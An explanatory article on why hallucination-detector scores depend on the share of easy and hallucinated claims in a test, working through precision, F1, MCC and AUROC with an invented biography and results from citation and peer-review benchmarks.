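# Base rates of easy claims and the inflated accuracy of hallucination detectors

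## What do hallucination detectors judge, and which claims are easy?

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement by a model that is false, or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on. A summary can meet just one of these definitions, either by adding a true fact that is missing from the document or by accurately repeating the document's mistake. A hallucination detector is any method that scores or labels a model's output as hallucinated or not. Developers use detectors to filter answers and to compare models.

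Published scores for hallucination detectors depend heavily on which statements are in the test. Much of what a model writes is hard to get wrong ("she is a scientist") or impossible to check ("she inspired many"). A detector gets credit for not flagging such statements, even if it cannot tell a true date from a false one.

### One biography, ten claims

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a biography of the chemist Ada Lindqvist, an invented person, and gets this:

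> Ada Lindqvist is a chemist who has built a career in science. She took her doctorate at Uppsala University, in Sweden, in 1987. Her research on battery electrolytes won the Halden Prize. She is an inspiring figure. Her ideas may well have influenced younger scientists.

Suppose too that everything checkable in it is true except the year, which should be 1991. The text splits into ten claims.

| Claim | Kind | True? |
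|---|---|---|
| She is a person | generic | yes |
| She has had a career in science | generic | yes |
| She is a chemist | safe | yes |
| Uppsala University is in Sweden | safe | yes |
| She took her doctorate at Uppsala University | substantive | yes |
| She took her doctorate in 1987 | substantive | no |
| She did research on battery electrolytes | substantive | yes |
| That research won the Halden Prize | substantive | yes |
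| She is an inspiring figure | uncheckable | no evidence could settle it |
| Her ideas may well have influenced younger scientists | uncheckable | no evidence could settle it |

A generic claim is true of nearly everything in its domain. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples for biographies, such as that the subject "is a person", "breathes" or "exists". A safe claim is a little more informative, but the model almost never gets it wrong. Here the request already contained the word "chemist", and the location of Uppsala University appears in a great many texts. Uncheckable claims are opinions, suggestions, hedges and vague statements. The term "easy claim" covers all of these, and six of the ten claims are easy. The other four are substantive, meaning that they are specific and checkable, and that a reader might copy them into an article and a model could plausibly get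 them wrong.

The proportions are made up, but the mixture is typical. Jiang and colleagues include a model-written biography of the French footballer Adil Rami that mentions his position and his move to AC Milan alongside his involvement in "various charitable activities".

### Where the claims come from

The splitting follows a procedure proposed in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which breaks a text into atomic facts (short sentences that each carry one piece of information) and checks each fact against a chosen knowledge source. The text's score, called its factual precision, is the share of its facts that are supported. A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, leaving out requests it declines to answer. Jiang and colleagues call the general scheme Decompose-Then-Verify, which is the same as split-then-verify.

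Min and colleagues wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because one sentence often contains both supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two kinds. One model-written sentence in their data lists Ylona Garcia's television appearances and yields eight facts. Annotators marked four as supported, two as unsupported, and two as irrelevant because they only describe shows named in the unsupported facts. Two of the four supported facts, that *ASAP* is a TV show and what its initials stand for, are about a programme rather than Garcia.

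The human study in *FActScore* used biographies that models wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the splits of each biography into single facts, annotators revised them, and a second group labelled each fact against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not conflict with itself, and that every fact has equal weight. Under the equal-weight assumption, "she is a person" counts as much as the year of her doctorate. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, also weights every fact equally.

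Min and colleagues picked biographies partly because they contain specific statements and few debatable ones, but some claims were still uncheckable. When two annotators disagreed about a claim, 21% of the time it was because the claim was subjective, such as the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer".

Their data also show why nobody can draw up a fixed list of safe claims. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, so a birthplace may well be safe for a head of state but substantive for a minor painter. How a claim looks is also a poor guide to whether it is safe. Several automatic checkers accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

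### Five units, five base rates

A detector may label individual claims or other units, such as whole responses. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the whole response as the most widely studied unit. They use it in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, because finer units are hard to define consistently across summaries, code and mathematics.

Some datasets label smaller units. *HalluEntity* (2025) labels 18,785 entities in biographies written by ChatGPT. According to *Enoki* (2026), these entities include predicates and phrase groups as well as names. Tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, are smaller still. *LEMON* (2026) counts a token as incorrect if any of its characters falls inside a hallucinated span. Some work combines units. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) has labels for entity spans and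 a detector score for every token.

The choice of unit changes the share of hallucinated items, which is the prevalence or base rate of the test. The Lindqvist biography contains one wrong year. With the uncheckable claims counted as sound, and words standing in for tokens, the base rates are these:

| Unit | Items | Hallucinated | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 5 | 1 | 20% |
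| Claim | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Name or date | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Word | 45 | 1 | 2% |

Smaller units do not always have a lower prevalence of hallucinations. Names and dates carry much of the substantive content, so testing them alone skips most of the easy claims, which raises the prevalence. Testing predicates and other phrases as well brings it back down.

Real data show the same kind of shift. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports manual labels for 400 dialogues of two question-and-answer pairs each. Hallucinations appeared in 163 dialogues (41%) and in 251 of the 800 pairs (31%). If they had occurred independently across pairs, about 53% of dialogues would have contained one. The actual share is lower because hallucinations clustered in the same dialogues. The counts imply that 88 of the 163 affected dialogues had hallucinations in both pairs. *Not Wrong,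 But Untrue* (2025), a small study of answers about a set of documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Its averages for the three tools imply about 31 hallucinations in those 12 answers.

Because of this clustering, no fixed factor converts a rate per claim into a rate per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with older models, gives both rates. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 with thinking, the two figures were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. If o3's errors were independent, at roughly nine claims per answer, about 70% of its responses would have contained at least one. The reported figure is lower partly because errors cluster and partly because it counts only major errors. OpenAI again measures errors both ways in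 *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), using prompts chosen for their difficulty, and cautions that the values do not reflect how common errors are in production.

### How detectors work

Some detectors check a claim against sources, either supplied with the task or retrieved by the detector. Others sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. A third group uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words or by a confidence estimate it generates when prompted. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing its output. A language model can also serve as a judge that takes the output, often with evidence, and returns a verdict.

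Agreement and confidence are indirect evidence, since a model can confidently repeat the same error in every sample. But no family of detectors is clearly best, even though some have access to more information than others. Li and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a hallucinated response a higher risk score than a correct one, where guessing gives 50%. On one small Llama model, detectors that use only text averaged 66.1%, those that use probabilities 66.5%, and those that use internal states 65.9%. Results varied far more within the last group than between these averages, ranging from 56.7% to 75.5%.

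### Four cells and what follows from them

A detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. With hallucination as the positive class, the four cells of the confusion matrix are:

| | Detector flags the item | Detector passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is hallucinated | true positive | false negative |
| Item is sound | false positive | true negative |

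Accuracy is the share of all items that are true positives or true negatives. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high.

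If 50 of 1,000 claims (5%) are false, a detector that never flags anything is right about the other 950, so it has 95% accuracy but zero recall. A second detector that catches 40 of the 50 false claims and wrongly flags 60 true ones has 80% recall, a 6.3% false-positive rate, 40% precision and an F1 of 0.53. Most people would rather have the second detector than none, yet its accuracy is 93%, two points lower than the first's.

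A base rate of 5% is plausible. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims from systems of several interacting models, of which 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable. If the unverifiable claims count as not hallucinated, a detector that never flags a claim would be 93.5% accurate on that set.

F1 is low for a detector that flags nothing, but it can be high for one that flags everything if many of the facts are unsupported. Min and colleagues scored two trivial checkers, with unsupported facts as the positive class. The checker that accepts every fact got an F1 of 0 on text from all three models. The checker that rejects every fact got 71.4 on text from InstructGPT and 30.9 on text from PerplexityAI, a search-based system with far fewer unsupported facts. Precision also falls as hallucinations become rarer, even when recall and the false-positive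 rate stay the same.

Easy claims can also make a detector that does flag claims look better than it is. Consider a detector that flags every specific claim and passes everything generic, safe or vague. On the Lindqvist biography, it flags all four substantive claims, including the one with the wrong year, so its recall is 100%. It also flags three of the nine sound claims, a false-positive rate of 33%. If the test includes only the four substantive claims, that rate rises to 100%, because the detector cannot tell a true specific claim from a false one. All of its true negatives were easy claims. Its precision is 25% on either test because it never flags an easy claim.

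### Two kinds of precision

Factual precision is a score for a text, whereas a detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The Lindqvist biography has a factual precision of 90% if the uncheckable claims count as supported, and 87.5% if the scorer drops them.

A method can estimate a model's overall factual precision very well while doing badly on individual claims. One automatic checker that Min and colleagues built, a small Llama model with retrieved Wikipedia passages, estimated PerplexityAI's factual precision at 71.6%, compared with 71.5% from human annotation. But its F1 at identifying unsupported facts in PerplexityAI's text was only 51.1. The overall estimate was accurate because missed errors and false alarms roughly cancelled out. Such a checker may be adequate for ranking models, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know which sentence to distrust.

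### A score belongs to a pair

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detection differ, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They define the score as the expected value of the benchmark's metric over the benchmark's distribution of items. The metric compares each item's label with the detector's output, after that output is converted into the form the benchmark requires.

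The conversion step is easy to overlook. It may involve setting a threshold, splitting a text into claims, or combining many small scores into one. If a detector scores every word of the Lindqvist biography and the benchmark wants one verdict per response, someone must choose how to combine the scores. Taking the highest word score might catch the wrong year, which an average would dilute among 44 other words. Word scores can be converted into a verdict on the response, but a verdict on the response cannot show which words are wrong. For detectors that work on claims, Belikova and Rykov treat the splitting as part of the detector because it determines which claims get checked and the denominator of the score.

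To test the metric, they took 154 English examples in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, treated one annotator's marks as the prediction, and scored them against the others'. With exact matching of spans, the score was 0.288 when the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.071 when it was everything that any of them had marked. With a metric that only requires the predicted span to lie inside a marked one, the same change of reference raised the score from 0.410 to 0.750. The marks being scored were the same throughout. This is good evidence that the metric and reference can change a score greatly, though the experiment used human marks in place of a detector's output and did not vary the mix of items.

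The mix of easy and substantive claims enters the formula through the distribution of items. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks along three axes: how the hallucinations arose, which types the labels distinguish, and which unit is labeled. None of these axes separates easy claims from substantive ones, so two benchmarks can match on all three and still differ in their share of easy claims. Removing the six easy claims from the Lindqvist biography leaves the unit, the labels and the detector unchanged, but it raises the prevalence of hallucinations from 10% to 25% and lowers the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything from 90% to 75%.

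## What happens to precision when hallucinations are rare?

The detector with 80% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate had a precision of 40% when 50 of 1,000 claims were false. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, a detector with the same two rates would flag 400 false claims and about 32 true ones, so its precision would be 93%. The increase comes entirely from the larger share of false claims.

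The general formula comes from counting flags. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Hallucinated items that the detector flags make up a share πR of everything tested, and sound items that it flags make up a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

> precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a flag given a hallucination into the chance of a hallucination given a flag. Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives a version that is easier to use:

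> correct flags / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × R/F

Precision depends on prevalence and on the ratio of the detector's recall to its false-positive rate, R/F. For at least half of the flags to be correct, this ratio must be at least the number of sound items per hallucinated one, which is 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. A detector with 80% recall therefore needs a false-positive rate of 4.2% or lower at a prevalence of 5%, and 1.6% or lower at 2%.

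### An older problem in computer security

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy alone and ignoring how common the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

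The network in the example produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 gives two correct alarms and about one false alarm a day, or 66% precision. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces precision to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

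A language model can be the detector in this calculation or the source of the errors being detected. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski considers a model that searches the day's news for an event with a one in 1,000 chance of having happened. If the model misses the event 1% of the time when it happened and reports it 1% of the time when it didn't, about ten out of eleven reports are false. Hallucinations in ordinary model output are much more common than Axelsson's intrusions, so a hallucination detector loses less precision, but the loss is still large.

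### From 85% to 9% with the same detector

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a detector from a language model's internal states. They took fifty questions with known answers and averaged the difference between the model's internal state after a correct answer and after wrong ones, which gave them a direction in the space of internal states. The detector scores a new answer by how far its state lies along that direction, and low-scoring answers are suspect.

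The detector was tested on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge exam. Each answer option counted as one item, giving 500 correct and 1,499 incorrect answers. A "hallucination" here is a wrong option written for the exam, so the 75% prevalence comes from the four-option format. With the threshold at zero, the detector has 56.9% recall and a 29.7% false-positive rate, according to curves that Armstrong and colleagues fitted to the scores. At 75% prevalence, its precision is 85.2%.

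That sounds good until one notices that flagging every answer would already give 75%. Armstrong and colleagues themselves attribute the high precision to the three-to-one ratio of wrong to right answers. Holding the two rates fixed and changing only the prevalence gives the following, per 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
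|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 427 | 74 | 85% |
| 50% | 285 | 149 | 66% |
| 25% | 142 | 223 | 39% |
| 5% | 28 | 282 | 9% |
| 2% | 11 | 291 | 4% |

When 5% of answers are hallucinated, about ten in every eleven flags are false alarms. Removing the flagged answers only lowers the share that are wrong from 5% to 3.1%.

### Which sound claims make up the difference?

The table assumes that the extra true answers at low prevalence are as hard for the detector as the true answers in the exam. In ordinary text, many of the extra true claims are easy, and a detector may almost never flag them.

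Suppose 1,000 claims include 50 false ones, 150 true substantive ones and 800 easy ones. Suppose also that the detector keeps its exam rates on the substantive claims and flags 2% of the easy ones. It then flags about 28 false claims, 45 true substantive claims and 16 easy claims, so its precision is 32%. That is much higher than the earlier 9%, although the prevalence is still 5%. On the 200 substantive claims alone, precision would be 39%.

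As in the Lindqvist biography, the easy claims also lower the false-positive rate, here from 29.7% to 6.4%. Predicting a detector's precision in use therefore requires both a realistic prevalence of hallucinations and a false-positive rate measured on the same mix of sound claims that the detector will check.

### Citation checkers

References are a convenient case because nearly every one is a specific, checkable claim. After the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, conferences began to screen submissions automatically. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools for this screening on 2,526 reference entries. The real entries come mostly from papers at five large machine-learning and vision conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the false ones by altering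 real entries or asking a language model to invent references, and collected 108 from published papers. The 14 types of error include a non-existent conference and a title that differs from the real one by a word or two.

The main comparison uses 1,119 entries, of which 54.2% are hallucinated. Kim and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate precision at prevalences closer to those of real submissions. The table gives some of their results, along with the precision on the benchmark itself, calculated from the same rates. DOI-only checks only whether a reference's digital identifier exists. The language models judged the references from memory.

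| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on benchmark | Precision on benchmark | Precision at 5% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.627 | 92% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.890 | 87% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.893 | 87% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| DOI-only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 0.347 | 86% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
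| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.766 | 71% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.727 | 61% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.1 has 71% precision on the benchmark, but when only 2% of references are hallucinated, about 24 of every 25 it flags are real. DOI-only has the lowest false-positive rate in the group, but its precision ranks only in the middle because it catches so few hallucinated references.

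Letting a model search databases did not solve the problem. With up to five lookups per entry, GPT-5.1's recall rose to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate rose to 47.8%, so its precision is only 4% when 2% of entries are false. The model tended to flag a reference if any one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues checked this with a simple title search in three databases. Flagging titles missing from at least one database produced a false-positive rate of 72.9%, compared with 4.9% when they flagged only titles missing from all three. The stricter rule also cut recall from 83.5% to 25.1%, because many false entries use the title of a real paper.

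Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 2% figure is a loose estimate. GPTZero's count amounts to 1.1% of papers, and the share of references must be far lower. If each affected paper had two fabricated references out of 50, the rate among references would be about 0.04%, and Gemini's precision would be about 0.4%. But *HALLMARK* also counts real works cited with the wrong venue or year, and these errors are probably more common than fabricated references. Whether they should count as hallucinations is unsettled, and Kim and colleagues found that the answer changes which checker ranks first.

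### Does the ranking carry over?

Kim and colleagues write that the relative ordering a benchmark establishes "transfers unchanged to any deployment prevalence". This is true of precision as long as each checker's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Changing the prevalence multiplies every checker's ratio of correct flags to false alarms by the same number, so their ranking by precision doesn't change. Gemini 2.5 Pro has higher precision than Claude Opus 4.7 at 2% prevalence, as it did on the benchmark (92% to 87%).

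The F1 ranking doesn't carry over. In terms of the same three quantities,

> F1 = 2πR / (πR + (1 − π)F + π)

and prevalence does not cancel when one compares two checkers. At the benchmark's high prevalence, a checker that flagged every reference would score 0.70, more than Gemini's 0.63. Kim and colleagues do restrict F1 comparisons to a single set of entries, but a reader who picks a tool from the F1 column will not get the one with the best precision.

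They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the labels. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. With q for the share of items flagged,

> MCC = (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

so MCC depends on prevalence too. Kim and colleagues note that it moves by at most 0.03 between two of their sets, but those sets are 54.2% and 62.5% hallucinated. Going down to 2% makes a much bigger difference:

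| | Claude Opus 4.7, benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7, 2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 87% | 92% | 10.7% | 16.3% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The two models' ranking on F1 reverses at a prevalence of about 6%. On MCC, Opus stays ahead at every prevalence, though its lead becomes very small. The three measures disagree at 2% prevalence because they give different weight to the extra hallucinations Opus catches and the extra false alarms it raises.

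This reversal between Opus and Gemini is not very solid, because the Opus figures come from September 2026 and Gemini's come from May. Kim and colleagues had also run Opus in May, with the same prompt and settings, and got 75.2% recall and a false-positive rate of 7.2%. At a prevalence of 2%, those rates would give Opus 17.6% precision, slightly above Gemini's 16.3%, and they would also put Opus ahead on F1 and MCC. Gemini's false-positive rate is uncertain too, because it rests on only about 25 false alarms among roughly 500 real references. Given sampling error, Gemini's precision could be anywhere from about 12% to 24%. GPT-5.1 against Gemini is a safer example, because both sets of answers date from May. GPT-5.1 has the higher F1 on the benchmark (0.77 against 0.63), but Gemini's precision is four times as high at 2% prevalence.

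The condition that the two rates stay the same often fails too. On papers from 2024 and 2025, Gemini's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 25%, apparently because the model treated unfamiliar papers as suspicious. Opus's rate barely changed in the May runs, from 7.2% to 7.3%. At a prevalence of 2%, the rates on recent papers imply a precision of about 5% for Gemini and 17% for Opus, although the two checkers were roughly level on older papers. Kim and colleagues caution that Opus may have seen the recent papers in training.

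### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 reviews

*HALLMARK*'s figures for low prevalence are calculated, but *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured detectors on real text in which errors were rare. It studies peer review and defines a hallucination as a claim in a review that the submitted paper contradicts or doesn't support. The researchers built a large synthetic set by having a language model insert such errors into human-written reviews from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Two experts then compared 1,161 authentic NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. Reviewers made these errors, although "hallucination" usually refers to a model's errors.

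| Detector | Hallucinations found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on synthetic errors in ICLR reviews. The model found all 20 hallucinations, but only 20 of its 272 flags (7.4%) were correct. They also checked 200 consecutive flags from a larger set of real reviews, and 11 (5.5%) were hallucinations.

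On synthetic errors in NeurIPS reviews, a Qwen3-32B detector trained on ICLR data had 87% precision and 85% recall. Together with its accuracy of 86%, these figures imply that about half of the test reviews contained hallucinations and that the false-positive rate was about 13%. On the authentic reviews the false-positive rate was 22.1%. So two things got worse at once, and the formula can separate them by changing one quantity at a time:

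| | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | about 50% | 85% | about 13% | 87% |
| With the real prevalence | 1.7% | 85% | about 13% | 10% |
| With the real false-positive rate too | 1.7% | 85% | 22.1% | 6.3% |
| Authentic reviews | 1.7% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.4% |

Nearly all of the fall in precision comes from the change in prevalence. The exact split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since the same rise in the false-positive rate would have lowered precision by about seven points at the original prevalence instead of four. The effects on the ratio of correct flags to false alarms don't depend on the order. The change in prevalence cut that ratio by a factor of about 58, and the higher false-positive rate cut it by a further factor of 1.7.

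A factor of 1.7 is small next to 58, but it adds about 100 false alarms for someone to read. Adjusting a benchmark score for prevalence would have predicted 10% precision, which is still too high. Lin and colleagues identified one cause: reviewers quote exaggerated claims from the paper, and the detector attributes the exaggeration to the reviewer. The synthetic set may also have been cleaner to begin with, because they inserted errors only into reviews that agreed with the summary review of the same paper.

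Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a detector can have high precision even when hallucinations are rare. The ratio of its recall (85%) to its false-positive rate (0.3%) is over 300, which more than makes up for a prevalence of 1.7%. Luck could easily explain the difference between finding 17 of the 20 hallucinations and finding all of them, but not the difference between 3 false alarms and 252. Opus's false-positive rate can vary, however. In the September run of *HALLMARK*, it wrongly flagged 15.4% of real references.

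### When low precision is good enough

Lin and colleagues propose the fine-tuned detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision, so they don't regard its 7.4% precision as a failure. An editor who read all 1,161 reviews would find 20 hallucinations, or about one per 58 reviews. The editor could instead read only the 272 flagged reviews, 77% fewer, and still find all 20, or about one per 14.

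Whether that is worthwhile depends on the alternative and on the harm a missed hallucination would do. Opus's 20 flags contain 17 of the hallucinations. Switching to the fine-tuned detector means reading another 252 reviews to find three more, or 84 reviews per extra hallucination. Checking a flag is worthwhile when the harm from a missed hallucination, multiplied by the precision, exceeds the effort of the check. At the fine-tuned detector's 7.4% precision, the harm must be at least 14 times the effort, and at GPT-5.1's 4.0%, at least 25 times. Missing an invented drug dose would easily do that much harm, but missing a wrong page number probably wouldn't.

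Kim and colleagues also accept low precision where missing a fabrication would have serious consequences or where people have time to check the flags. A second checker can then reach higher precision on the flagged reviews, because hallucinations are more common among them. Of the 272 reviews that the fine-tuned detector flagged, 7.4% contain a hallucination, compared with 1.7% of all reviews. A second checker with 85% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would reduce them to 17 hallucinations and about 13 false alarms, for a precision of 57%. Used alone on all the reviews, it would reach only 23%. The 57% figure assumes that the two checkers err independently, and they may not, since a quoted exaggeration could fool both.

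*HALLMARK* includes an example of a two-stage detector. Kim and colleagues' own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, runs first, and only the entries it can't decide go to a language model with database access. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the detector had 99.0% recall and a 3.7% false-positive rate, which gives about 35% precision at a prevalence of 2%. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark.

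The case for screening assumes that people keep reading the flags. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in the longer version from 2000, cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. No one had tested this for intrusion detection at the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

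Low precision is much harder to defend when a flag has consequences before anyone checks it. Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, and recommend using flags only to prompt human review. ICLR 2026 rejected papers without review for hallucinated references, but only after confirming that the references were hallucinated. It reported a significant false-positive rate for its automated checker.

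## Do ranking metrics such as AUROC remove the problem?

Precision, F1 and MCC change with prevalence even when the detector stays the same, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated item gets a higher risk score than a random sound one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each comparison uses one item from each class, so the relative sizes of the classes don't matter. If a tester includes each sound claim ten times instead of once, prevalence might drop from 50% to 9%, but AUROC doesn't change.

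AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Recall uses only hallucinated items and the false-positive rate uses only sound ones, so AUROC does not depend on the ratio between the two classes.

Many papers choose AUROC for this reason. *CodeTD* (2026), on hallucinations in code, uses it "to account for possible class imbalance". Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) had a particularly good reason to use it in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, which compares detectors across five languages. One Llama model named 86% of capitals correctly in English but only about 31% in Urdu. A metric that changed with prevalence would have mixed this drop in the model's accuracy with any drop in the detector's performance.

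### Two kinds of sound claim

Prevalence is only one of the ways in which tests differ. Let w be the share of the sound claims that are easy. A random sound claim is easy with probability w and substantive with probability 1 − w, so

> AUROC = w × (AUROC against easy claims) + (1 − w) × (AUROC against substantive claims)

Both terms use the same hallucinated claims and differ only in which sound claims they compare them with. Copying every sound claim ten times does not change w, but adding a thousand statements like "she is a person" does.

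The false-positive rate is an average with the same weights:

> F = w × F(easy) + (1 − w) × F(substantive)

Adding 800 easy, sound claims lowered one detector's false positive rate from 29.7% to 6.4% because the detector rarely flagged them. Recall doesn't depend on sound claims, so it doesn't change. Adding such claims therefore shifts the ROC curve to the left and increases the area under it.

A detector that flags every specific claim and nothing else ranks each false claim above every easy claim and level with every true substantive one. Its AUROC is therefore w + (1 − w)/2, where w is the share of true claims that are easy. In the Lindqvist biography, six of the nine true claims are easy, so the AUROC is 0.83. If 80% of the true claims were easy, it would be 0.90.

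Easy claims can also reverse a comparison. The numbers here are illustrative, with 80% of the sound claims easy:

| | Against easy claims | Against substantive claims | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.860 |
| Detector B | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.924 |

A paper that introduced B as the successor to A would report a gain of more than six points, even though B is four points worse on the claims that a reader might act on. B scores higher overall than A whenever easy claims make up more than 31% of the sound claims.

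A is the better detector for deciding which dates to trust. B's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms on easy claims, which someone who has to look at every flag would notice. But a reader can dismiss a flag on "she is a person" at a glance, whereas they would have to look up a doctorate date.

The effect also occurs outside language models. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2023) generated 1,000 positive items and 1,000 difficult negative ones, then added easy negatives. AUROC was 0.68 with 100 easy negatives, 0.85 with 1,000, and 0.96 with 10,000, although the difficult negatives were equally difficult in each case. On two real data sets, census records and mammograms, removing the easiest half of the test negatives lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09.

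### Pooling several tasks

In the A and B example, a detector with a higher AUROC than the other against each kind of sound claim would also have a higher AUROC overall, because the overall figure is an average of the two. This need not hold when a benchmark pools several tasks, each with its own hallucinated and sound items, because the pooled AUROC also compares hallucinated items from one task with sound items from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical data, splits AUROC into these within-group and cross-group terms. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) later presented such a decomposition as the first formal one, as far as its authors knew.

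The cross-group terms can change which of two scores has the higher AUROC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks perfectly within each of three groups but orders items from different groups almost entirely by group. Its AUROC is 1 on each group alone, 0.75 on an equal mix of two groups, and 0.67 on an equal mix of all three. A second score, with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix, is worse in each group and on every mix of two, but better on the equal mix of three.

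Movahhedrad and colleagues then looked for such reversals in saved results for 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers by one language model, covering exam questions, questions about stories, school mathematics and trivia. Among the 595 pairs of scores, they found 66 in which one score won on all four tasks but lost on some mix of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they used ranks to put each method's scores on a common scale across tasks. The search allowed any mix of tasks, and they don't claim that the reversing mixes are realistic. Checking the labels also changed several of the reversals they selected. Still, a win on every task doesn't guarantee a win on the pooled set.

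### AUPRC and its baseline

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detector that assigns scores at random flags hallucinated and sound items at the same rate, so its precision at every threshold, and therefore its AUPRC, equals the share of items that are hallucinated. An AUPRC of 0.70 is excellent when 2% of items are hallucinated but worse than guessing when 75% are.

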